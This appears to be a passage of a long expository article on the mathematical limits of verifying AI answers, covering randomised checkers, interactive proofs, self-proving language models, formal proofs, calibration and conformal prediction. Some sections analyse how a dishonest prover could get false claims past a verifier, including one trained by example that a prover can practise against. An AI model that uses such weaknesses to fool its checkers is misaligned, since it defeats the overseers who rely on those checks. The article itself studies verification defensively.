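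The theorem fails at exactly half, where a program can get one of every two answers right on an uncomputable problem. Austinat and colleagues show this with a number x between 0 and 1 whose digits no program can compute. Each question is whether a given fraction is below x. Given two different fractions, a program can answer "yes" for the smaller and "no" for the larger. If x is above both, the first answer is right. If x is below both, the second is right. If x lies between them, both are right.

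The threshold resembles the coin-flip limit, since in both cases anything better than one half can be turned into certainty. But the coin-flip limit concerns the chance of being right on each input separately, while Trakhtenbrot's theorem involves no randomness and concerns the share of correct answers in a batch of questions. An answer may depend on which other questions are in the batch, and the proof has to compare batches.

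The two also differ in what is possible below the threshold. A fair coin has a one-half chance of being right on any yes-or-no question, but a program that uses no coins can get an entire batch wrong. For any such program that answers halting questions in batches of 100, one can write 100 programs that each contain the code of all 100. Each runs the answering program on the whole batch and does the opposite of what it predicts for that program, so all 100 answers are wrong. The same construction works against a checker without coins that judges dosing questions in batches.

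Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns a score that an AI would have to reach on every possible batch, including one written to defeat it. The theorem doesn't prevent an AI from scoring 95% on a benchmark, which is one batch or a sample from one source.

### More than half of a long list

One half can also be the limit when the questions form a single endless list and accuracy is the share answered correctly so far. Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic density and the coarse computability bound*, show that any uncomputable yes-or-no problem can be written as a list on which no program keeps this share above any fixed number greater than one half.

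They repeat each question of the original problem, so that the positions from n! up to just before (n + 1)! all hold question n. Question 5, for example, fills the 600 positions from 120 to 719, while all the earlier questions together fill only 120. Because each block is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, a program whose overall share of correct answers stayed above, say, 51% would have to be right in more than half of every block from some point on. A majority vote within each of those blocks would give the answer to the original question, and a table could supply the first few answers. The original problem would then be computable, which it isn't, so no such program exists.

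Jockusch and Schupp spread the same problem's questions thinly, putting them at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and making the right answer "no" everywhere else. Only 20 of the first million positions then contain a hard question, so a program that always answers "no" is right on at least 99.998% of them. A program can therefore score almost 100% on this list but at most about half on the earlier one, even though anyone who could answer one list completely could also answer the other.

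To remove this dependence, mathematicians group together all problems that are equally hard, meaning that a program given the answers to one could solve any other. They then ask what share of inputs a program can answer correctly on the least favourable problem in the group. *The Gamma question for many-one degrees* (Harrison-Trainor, 2016) reports a result by Benoit Monin that this share can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Randomised checkers can always toss a coin, which rules out 0, so their best guarantee is either 1/2 or 1.

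### Whether a real computer could meet the failing input

Every real computer has finite memory, and every chatbot caps the length of a question. That leaves finitely many possible questions, so a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect checker. This objection is correct because the coin-flip limit applies only when questions can be any length. No theorem about infinitely many inputs rules out a perfect checker for inputs of up to a million characters.

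Nobody could build the table, however, because 100 symbols allow 10^100 different questions of just 50 characters. Valmari notes that the right table exists for any size limit, even if nobody knows what is in it.

For the halting problem, a much shorter program can replace the table. There are more than 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, but the checker only needs to store how many of them halt, a number of about 1,000 bits. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt. Waiting for the slowest halting program would take unimaginably long, and no general method exists for finding the stored number.

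Valmari also shows that a halting tester that never errs or abstains on programs of up to n characters must itself have at least n characters, minus a constant that depends on the language. The failing-input construction implies a similar limit for the dosing questions. The failing input is at most 4,400 characters longer than the model and the checker together, so a coinless checker that is right on all questions of up to a million characters must have at least 995,600 characters, less the length of the model. A perfect checker for questions of bounded length is possible, but it has to grow as the bound rises.

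Bastounis and colleagues have two replies to the finite-machine objection. They first argue, using the scrollbar example, that people have no maximum length for questions. A person can skip nearly all of the string in that example, but any character may matter in a program that describes a drug's rate. Someone who read one character per second for 80 years without sleep would read about 2.5 billion characters, so people have a maximum length for such questions too.

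Their second and stronger reply is that failing inputs need not be much longer than the program that fails on them. For a model that answers every dosing question, they can write down a trillion questions it gets wrong, each at most 3,312 characters longer than the model's program. If that program has 10,000 characters, a limit of 20,000 characters per question does not exclude them. If the program is as long as a large language model, any realistic limit excludes the questions built this way. This does not show that the model is safe, because the result gives only an upper bound on the length of failing questions, and Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI will also fail on shorter ones.

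Such questions would hardly ever arise by accident. A trillion is a tiny fraction of the 10^26,624 possible texts of 13,312 characters drawn from 100 symbols. The questions contain a working copy of the model and instructions to contradict it, which people who want to know a drug dose do not write. The rates people ask about come from measurements and are usually short decimals, which any program can compare exactly.

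Other difficult questions need no copy of the model. Someone could write a short program that returns two equal rates unless a search finds a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, in which case one rate is slightly lower. To be sure of the right verdict, a checker may have to settle the conjecture. As with any single question, some program gives the right verdict, but perhaps no existing checker can work it out. Somebody has to construct this question too, although a mathematician might do so out of curiosity rather than to defeat an AI.

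The average error rate is a more useful measure than the worst case when inputs arise by chance. It is a poor measure for a checker that guards a payment system or a software update, because attackers look for inputs on which the checker fails and need to find only one.

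## The view that answers can be made checkable

A checker that guards a payment system must be reliable even when an attacker chooses the input. For many problems, a randomised checker can achieve this by choosing its test at random after the attacker has submitted an answer, so the attacker cannot know which test the answer will face. Such a checker can reach 99.9999% certainty on every input, in the strict sense that Bastounis and colleagues use. This is possible when the problem is computable, and practical when there is a quick test or the model supplies evidence with its answer.

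### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, a program can combine every row of A with every column of B by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries of the product, or n³ in all. Faster methods exist, but no known method needs only about n² steps.

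Dumas and Kaltofen (2018), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, consider a customer who pays a cloud service for a long calculation. Before paying, the customer wants to check the result for less than it would cost to repeat the work. For a claimed product C, a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s does this:

1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
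2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives a list of n numbers, A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r to get another list, Cr.
4. Return "correct" if the two lists agree and "incorrect" otherwise.

If C really is AB, the lists agree whatever the coins show. Suppose instead that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the service returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four equally likely choices of r:

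| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | "correct" |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | "correct" |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | "incorrect" |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | "incorrect" |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so it affects the result only if the second toss gives a 1. The checker misses it half the time. Some errors are easier to catch. If the second row of C were (9, 7), only tosses of (0, 0) would let it pass.

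No wrong answer has a better than even chance of passing. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong in row i and column j, the entry d_ij of D is not zero. Now toss the coin for r_j last. The other tosses have already fixed the rest of the sum for row i at some number S, so

entry i of Dr = S if r_j = 0, and S + d_ij if r_j = 1.

These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the last toss exposes the error with probability at least one half.

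A developer can run the test 20 times with fresh tosses and return "incorrect" if any run fails. A right answer still always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 2^−20, less than one in a million. The earlier multiplication checker, which compared remainders, had no such guarantee, because an error of 1,155 got past all four of its tests. In the matrix test, for any wrong matrix, at least half of the possible lists r expose the error.

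For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 runs take at most six billion multiplications. The textbook method of recomputing the product takes a trillion, or about 170 times as many.

This does not contradict the coin-flip limit. A program without coins can check C perfectly by multiplying A by B, so the coins only save time. How much time coins can save in general is an open question, known as P versus BPP. The test also depends on having exact numbers. If the entries were given as programs, like the rates in the dosing questions, the coin-flip limit would apply again, even to matrices with a single entry.

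### Running the program again

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a more general approach, in which the checker may run the program under test again on other inputs. Given a program and an input, their program checker must, with high probability, return "correct" if the program is right on every input and "buggy" if it is wrong on the given input. The checker may return either verdict if the program is right on that input but wrong on another.

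Suppose a program determines whether a sudoku grid has a solution, and it returns "yes" for a grid with 51 blank squares. The checker can write a digit in one of the blanks and run the program on the new grid, trying other digits until the program returns "yes" again. It then moves on to the next blank. If the program returns "no" for all nine digits in some square, its answers are inconsistent, and the checker returns "buggy". Otherwise the checker fills the grid and can test directly whether it obeys the rules.

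Checking an answer this way may take 459 more runs of the program. Dumas and Kaltofen point out that program checkers of this kind can take longer than the work they check. The method also works only for "yes" answers, because a grid without a solution cannot be filled in.

Blum and Kannan's definition is easier to satisfy than the one in the coin-flip theorem. Any program that always answers dosing questions gets some of them wrong, so its program checker can meet both conditions by returning "buggy" every time.

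### Questioning an untrusted prover

A claim that something does not exist is often hard to support with a single piece of evidence. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues and, separately, László Babai introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker can gather evidence by asking questions. The checker, called the verifier, is a fast program that makes random choices. It questions a prover, which has unlimited computing power but may give false answers. After the exchange, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

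An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that for every true claim there is a prover that gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. The largest such chance is the soundness error:

ε = sup over false claims x and provers P* of Pr[ the verifier accepts x after questioning P* ].

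The probability is over the verifier's coin tosses, so the limit applies to each false claim separately. It also applies to provers that have access to the verifier's program.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, use the example of a prover who claims that two networks have different layouts, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. Suppose that each network has four points. The first is a line with the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The second is a star, in which point 1 has a link to each of the others. One round goes like this:

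1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose a network, and gets the line.
2. It renumbers the points at random. Suppose that 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 2.
3. It sends the prover the resulting links, which are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, but not the coin toss or the renumbering.
4. The prover finds that no point has three links, and replies that the verifier chose the line.
5. The reply matches the coin, so the prover passes the round.

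Now suppose the claim is false because the second network is also a line, with the links 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4. After a random renumbering, either network is equally likely to become any of the 12 possible lines on four points. The message therefore contains no information about the coin flip, and even a prover with unlimited computing power will guess the flip correctly only half the time. After 24 rounds, the chance of accepting the false claim is 2^−24, or about one in 17 million.

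The verifier could compare such small networks by itself. For large ones, no one knows of a general kind of evidence that a verifier could check quickly without asking questions. A program checker can use the same test, with the program in place of the prover.

The sum-check protocol is a more powerful interactive proof, which lets a verifier check a sum that is much too long to calculate. Take the formula f(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1:

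1. The prover sends g(x) = 8x + 1 as a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover must now show that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) equals g(7), which is 57.
3. The prover sends h(y) = 15y + 21 as a formula for f(7, y). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 57.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and works out that f(7, 4) and h(4) are both 81.

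If the prover claimed that the sum was 12, it would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 10x + 1. This equals the true formula, 8x + 1, only at x = 0. If the verifier picks any other x, the prover has another false claim to defend. In practice, the verifier works with remainders after division by a large prime p. It then has p values to choose from, so the prover's chance of escaping in each round is at most 1/p.

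With m unknowns the sum has 2^m terms, but the conversation has only m rounds. Shu and colleagues use a version with up to 400 unknowns, in which two different formulas can agree at up to five values. The soundness error is therefore at most 5 × 400/p. They take p = 2^61 − 1, so the error is less than 2^−50 for a sum with up to about 10^120 terms.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A verifier can do even more by comparing the replies of two provers that cannot communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a system of this kind for computations of any length T. The verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, plus a fixed power of log T, and log T is only about 60 for a computation of 10^18 steps.

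Interactive proofs are still limited to computable problems. Given enough time, a program could go through every possible conversation and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the checker. This would separate true claims from false ones. No program can do that for all the dosing questions, so no interactive proof can cover them all.

A rejection is also weaker than a verdict of "incorrect", because the prover may have failed to defend a true claim. The user can rely on the verifier's acceptance, but learns about as much from a rejection as from "I don't know".

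### Language models as provers

A language model can act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer was correct. They call these self-proving models.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. As evidence, the model supplies the whole numbers 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. This proves the answer, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so cannot be larger than 53. If the model claims 51, the verifier finds that 51 does not divide 212. If the model claims 1, which does divide both, no pair of whole numbers will pass the check, because adding or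 subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. The verifier uses no randomness, and its soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained small models with 6.3 million learned numbers on pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
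| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row gave correct answers without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. A user who relied only on proved answers would have had to discard those answers. Training on the intermediate steps of the calculation removed most of this loss. Training with rewards helped less and took far longer, and a single run lasted more than a month.

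The verifier's soundness holds for every pair of numbers and every model, including one built to deceive. The 96% is an average over pairs from one source, and could fall if users asked about other numbers. More answers would then go unproved, but the verifier would still never accept a wrong one.

Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each kind of question. Shu and colleagues instead tested ten general language models, which could write and run code, on 100 tasks. In 36 tasks, the model had to submit a single piece of evidence. Another 40 required a conversation with the verifier, using the network test, the sum-check protocol and four other interactive proofs. The remaining 24 used existing proof-checking software. Each model had ten minutes and one attempt per task.

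All six interactive proofs have a soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million. Shu and colleagues proved this bound mathematically, so it does not depend on how the models behaved. Every task involved a true claim, so the scores measure only how often a model can prove something true.

The best model on the interactive tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 24 of the 40, and the worst, Kimi K3, passed three. In eight of its 16 failures, Sol found a correct method but failed to carry it out. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed nine tasks without help. It passed 14 when given practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, and 22 when the prompt explained how each task had been constructed and suggested a strategy.

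### Proofs that need no coins

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It always stops, and because it uses no randomness, it gives the same result every time. If the rules are sound and the software has no relevant bugs, an accepted proof makes the claim certain. The 24 tasks with existing software used three such tools: Lean, which mathematicians use for theorems; Dafny, which checks that a program meets stated conditions; and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

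Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof of any claim that has one. If a claim has no proof, the search never ends. Some true claims, like some right answers to dosing questions, have no proof from the proof assistant's axioms, so no procedure can find a proof for every true claim.

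In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, on the project. Proofs about software used to take experts years, and those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

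The proofs for one library, written for RISC-V chips, establish that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee includes inputs that an attacker would look for and that ordinary tests might never try. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found in the code. A sound proof assistant would not accept a proof that faulty code was safe.

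The guarantee covers only the property stated in the theorem. The RISC-V proofs concern memory errors in test programs that do one thing at a time. A program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong result.

### Getting the question right

Every method so far needs a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for a greatest common divisor but not for "a fair contract". If the definition is wrong, a valid proof shows only that the answer meets the wrong definition.

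*State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a proof that someone ran a given program correctly from a proof that the program does what it should. This distinction is easy to overlook. For example, a cloud service could give a valid proof that it ran a particular language model on the question "What is 17 times 24?" and that the model returned 418, even though the correct answer is 408.

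Some tasks depend on human judgement, which no one can write down as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats this judgement as an oracle that the prover and the verifier can both consult. It constructs doubly-efficient proofs, in which the prover needs only a realistic amount of computing time and the verifier needs much less. The verifier also consults people far less often than the task would require. Earlier proposals used debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. The paper uses a single prover because debate assumes that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which may not hold in practice.

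No system of this kind can cover every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The proof uses computations whose result can depend on all of the oracle's answers, so the verifier would have to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem in one of two ways. They may require the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. To change the result, a dishonest prover then has to falsify more than that share, and random spot checks will probably find a false answer. If the share is 1%, for example, 460 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing every false answer. The full protocols also make the prover show that it asked the oracle the right questions. Alternatively, they may require the oracle's answers to follow a simple algebraic formula. One query is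 then enough, but the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing time.

The robustness requirement rules out some important tasks. One is the paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. A single bad passage changes the result, so the task is not robust. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer does not solve this, because changing two answers about the same passage still changes the result. A looser question, such as whether at least 95% of the passages are acceptable, is robust for contracts well above or below that level.

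The proof also defines correctness by people's judgements, so if people would approve a harmful clause, a valid proof will confirm that it is acceptable.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

The guarantees change again if a person carries out the checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule written by a language model has any conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, checks it against the records, and rejects the schedule if the check fails.

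If the schedule has a conflict, a random check finds it with probability at least 1/J, provided that the organiser makes no mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a faulty schedule passes a round with probability at most

1 − c/J.

The organiser accepts the schedule after enough passes in a row to bring the chance of accepting a faulty one below a chosen limit. If there are ten requirements, c is 90% and the limit is 5%, a faulty schedule has at most a 0.91 chance of passing each check, so the organiser needs 32 passes in a row.

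More checks protect against false claims but also make it harder for true ones to pass. A good schedule has to pass all 32 checks, and any mistake by the organiser may cause a rejection. Even if the model always supplies the right records, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is only 0.9^32, or about 3%. If the organiser were right 99.9% of the time, 29 passes would be enough, and a good schedule would be accepted at least 97% of the time.

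Random checks are also a poor choice for this task. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need about three times as many checks as it takes to go through the whole list once. Random checks are worthwhile when each one has a good chance of exposing any error, as in Freivalds' test.

The formula requires a known value of c that holds in every round, whatever the model has said so far. A tired organiser facing a persuasive model may not meet that condition, and Zhang and colleagues leave the numbers to be justified in each application. They also ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and models, but not for others.

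Developers can also train a verifier instead of writing one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study neural networks that learn to question a prover from examples with known answers. Such training usually minimises the average error, which does not guarantee a low error on each input. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in an earlier training game, the verifier's best strategy need not give a valid proof system, even when one exists. A trained verifier may therefore be right about nearly all its examples and still accept some false claim every time, and a prover that can practise against it may find that claim.

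## What a calibrated confidence promises about a single answer

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers leaves its users to guess how often it is wrong. People who favour calibrated confidence want it instead to report a probability that the answer is correct, and they want those probabilities to be right on average. Weather forecasters already work this way. One dry day does not show that a forecast of "70% chance of rain" was wrong, but if it rains on only 40% of the days with that forecast, users should stop trusting it.

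### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it reports,

Pr[ the answer is correct | the reported confidence is p ] = p.

The probability is over the questions that users send, so it describes a group of answers that share the same confidence.

Developers often measure how far a system is from this ideal with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. For each bin b, which holds n_b answers, they compare the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b):

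ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Suppose a system reports 90% on 600 answers, of which 480 are right, and 60% on another 400, of which 240 are right. It is off by 10 percentage points in the 90% bin and exactly right in the 60% bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system reports 62% confidence on 500 answers and gets 78% of them right, then reports 78% confidence on 500 more and gets 62% of them right. It is more confident on the answers it gets right less often. A single bin from 60% to 80% gives an error of zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an error of 16 percentage points.

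Even with ideal bins, a calibration error of zero may give a user no way to tell which answers to trust. For example, a system that is right on 700 of 1,000 answers and reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its 300 wrong answers come with the same figure as its 700 right ones. Foster and Hart (2023) give a similar example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters when rainy and dry days alternate. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and the other gives 50% every day.

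The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Here are three systems that each get 700 of 1,000 answers right:

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 1,000 answers | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 750 answers (675 right), 10% on 250 (25 right) | 0 | 0.09 |
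| 100% on the 700 right answers, 0% on the 300 wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which is zero for all three systems, and a refinement score, which is low if the system separates right answers from wrong ones. A user who discards every answer with confidence below 80% keeps no answers from the system in the top row and 750 from the system in the middle row, 90% of which are right.

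### Why calibration doesn't conflict with the coin-flip limit

Calibration averages over many inputs, while the coin-flip limit concerns the checker's coin tosses on one fixed input. A developer can turn the system that always reports 70% into a randomised checker by having it return "correct" with probability 70%. This checker is the biased coin described earlier, and it judges each wrong answer correctly only 30% of the time, even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

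No program can report more than 50% confidence for every right answer to the dosing questions and less than 50% for every wrong one. A developer could turn such a program into a perfect checker by returning "correct" whenever the confidence was above 50%, and no perfect checker exists for these questions. Every program's confidence must therefore be on the wrong side of 50%, or exactly 50%, for some dosing questions.

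If a model is right on 99% of the dosing questions that doctors send, a checker that always reports 99% is perfectly calibrated for those doctors. Like a low error rate, this calibration can be lost if an attacker chooses the questions.

### An adversary who sees the forecast

Calibration on every possible sequence of questions would be a stronger guarantee, and coin tosses affect whether a forecaster can achieve it. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who consistently follows the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated in the long run, but he doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes.

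Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Imagine an adversary who controls the weather and sees each forecast x before choosing the true chance of rain, f(x):

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above 1/2.

Suppose it rains with probability 80% after a forecast of 30%, and with probability 30% after a forecast of 70%. Neither forecast matches the resulting probability of rain, so if the forecaster keeps repeating either one, the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast will settle at a different value from the forecast.

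Dawid gave an even simpler rule in the same year. The adversary makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a 30% forecast and on no day with a 70% forecast. Every forecast differs from the actual frequency of rain on the days it was given by at least 50 percentage points.

If the forecaster is a program that uses no randomness, the adversary can run it to learn each forecast in advance. The rule then works like the diagonal argument about drug doses. As with checkers, another forecaster can easily predict the sequence that defeats the first, by running the first program and reversing its forecasts.

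Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who tosses coins can bring the forecast probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events. A later method, in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, needs very little randomness. It chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, p and p + ε, so the adversary can know the forecast to within ε.

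In one version of the idea, the forecaster uses only the figures 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a record for each. Suppose it has rained on 46 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, six too many, and on 47 of the 100 days with a forecast of 50%, three too few. Today the forecaster says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds.

Rain would make the record for 40% worse or the record for 50% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster picks the probabilities so that these effects nearly cancel. Squaring the two imbalances and adding them gives 36 + 9 = 45. The expected total after today is about 45.7 if it rains and 45.6 if it stays dry, so the adversary gains almost nothing from either choice. The total grows so slowly that the imbalances shrink as a share of all days. That share levels off at a size that depends on the gap between neighbouring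 forecasts, which the forecaster can make as small as needed.

A suitable pair always exists. Days with a forecast of 0% can't have too little rain, and days with a forecast of 100% can't have too much, so somewhere in between the records switch from too much rain to too little. If one record is exactly balanced, the forecaster uses that figure.

This procedure uses only its past forecasts and their outcomes, without any observations of the weather. A similar system could report calibrated confidence in a model's answers without reading the questions. The procedure also needs to learn the truth after each forecast, and no program can supply the true answer to every dosing question.

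The coins do not make any individual forecast accurate either. Suppose the adversary knows today's probabilities but not how the coin will land, and makes it rain whenever the average of the possible forecasts is below 50%. In the example the average is about 47%, so it rains. Although the forecaster ends up calibrated, its expected squared error against this adversary is at least 0.25 every day, no better than always saying 50%.

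In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that a good calibration score is not evidence of expertise, since anyone can achieve one, and that the Brier score is a better test. They also show how to improve a forecaster's calibration without losing their expertise. For rain forecasts, the basic method takes all the past days given the same forecast and replaces that forecast with the share of those days on which it rained. Similarly, if a model has been right on 60% of the answers to which it gave 90% confidence, the method replaces 90% with 60%. The correction keeps the model's sorting of answers into more and less reliable groups, which is the part that takes expertise.

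### A range that is right nine times in ten

Conformal prediction makes a similar promise in another form. Instead of one answer with a confidence, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A simple version of the method has four steps:

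1. Use some past patients to fit any prediction method.
2. Apply it to 99 other past patients and record how far each prediction was from the truth.
3. Sort these 99 errors and call the 90th smallest q.
4. Tell each new patient to expect a result within q of the prediction.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than q, so the range contains the true result with probability at least 90%. This holds however blood pressure varies and however good or bad the prediction method is, though a bad method makes the ranges wider.

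The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose a tenth of the patients are under 25, and the method is always within 5 units for older patients but off by at least 20 for younger ones. A range of 5 units either way is then right for 90% of all patients but for none of the young ones. A 24-year-old who hears "90%" has been misled, although the figure is true for the clinic as a whole.

A guarantee for each individual patient would prevent this, but no useful method can give one without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that, when patients' features vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length. The clinic has almost certainly never seen a patient with exactly these features, so its past data can't show whether results might be quite different for such a patient. If the same features come up repeatedly, the clinic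 can learn from those cases, and this limit no longer applies.

A method can satisfy the individual guarantee and still be useless. One such method returns a range covering every possible number with probability 90%, and an empty range otherwise. The range contains the correct number for each patient with probability exactly 90%, but, much like the checker that tosses a fair coin, the method gives no information about any patient.

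The clinic could settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients. It can get this by raising overall coverage to 99%. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, that group's failure rate is at most 1% divided by a tenth, or 10%. But every patient's range becomes much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for every distribution can do substantially better, because a group here means any set of patients, including one that nobody would think of in advance.

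The clinic can do better if it names the groups beforehand. For example, it can run the method separately on patients under 25 and give them wider ranges. If it describes patients by only a few numbers, it can also require good coverage among patients similar to a given one. This requirement is again too strong to meet usefully if the clinic describes each patient by more than twice as many numbers as it has past patients. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) points out that one class of later compromises gives guarantees for the particular training data but still averages over the new cases.

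A developer can apply the same method to a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. The developer records the probability that the model gives to the right option on each of 99 questions with known answers, and takes the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 15%. For each new question, the system lists every option to which the model gives at least 15%. The list has at least a 90% chance of including the right option if the new questions come from the same source as the original 99.

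The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, so a user can't read a list with only one option as "90% sure of this answer". Suppose that 200 of 1,000 lists contain a single option, which is right in 100 cases, and that the other 800 lists are longer and all include the right option. Then 900 of the 1,000 lists include the right option, as guaranteed, but the system's most definite answers are right only half the time.

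### Probabilities for claims that are already settled

The answer to a dosing question is already right or wrong when a checker reports its confidence, as is any mathematical claim. When the question is fixed in this way, the confidence can only describe how far the checker has got in working out the truth. A doctor's prediction about a treatment is different because the result is still open when the doctor makes it.

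*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies uncertainty that can be reduced just by thinking. One of its examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably give this claim a probability of 10%.

The usual laws of probability do not allow a reasoner to be unsure of a digit that can be calculated. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, a true claim follows from any other claim, so if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain about the digit too. A perfectly consistent reasoner would have no doubts about any arithmetic that can be calculated, so these laws do not help a reasoner with limited time.

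Garrabrant and colleagues replace perfect consistency with a condition about an imaginary market. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. Each day, a slow process publishes newly proved theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast strategy can gain without limit by trading at these prices while risking only a limited sum. They construct an algorithm that meets this condition.

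The condition forces the price of every claim to settle. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. The price of every provable claim must approach one dollar, because if a claim had been proved and its price settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day for a sure gain of 10 cents. Likewise, the price of every refutable claim must approach zero.

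A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each new input. For large enough n, the inductor gives high probability by day n to the claim that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if that run would finish long after day n. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

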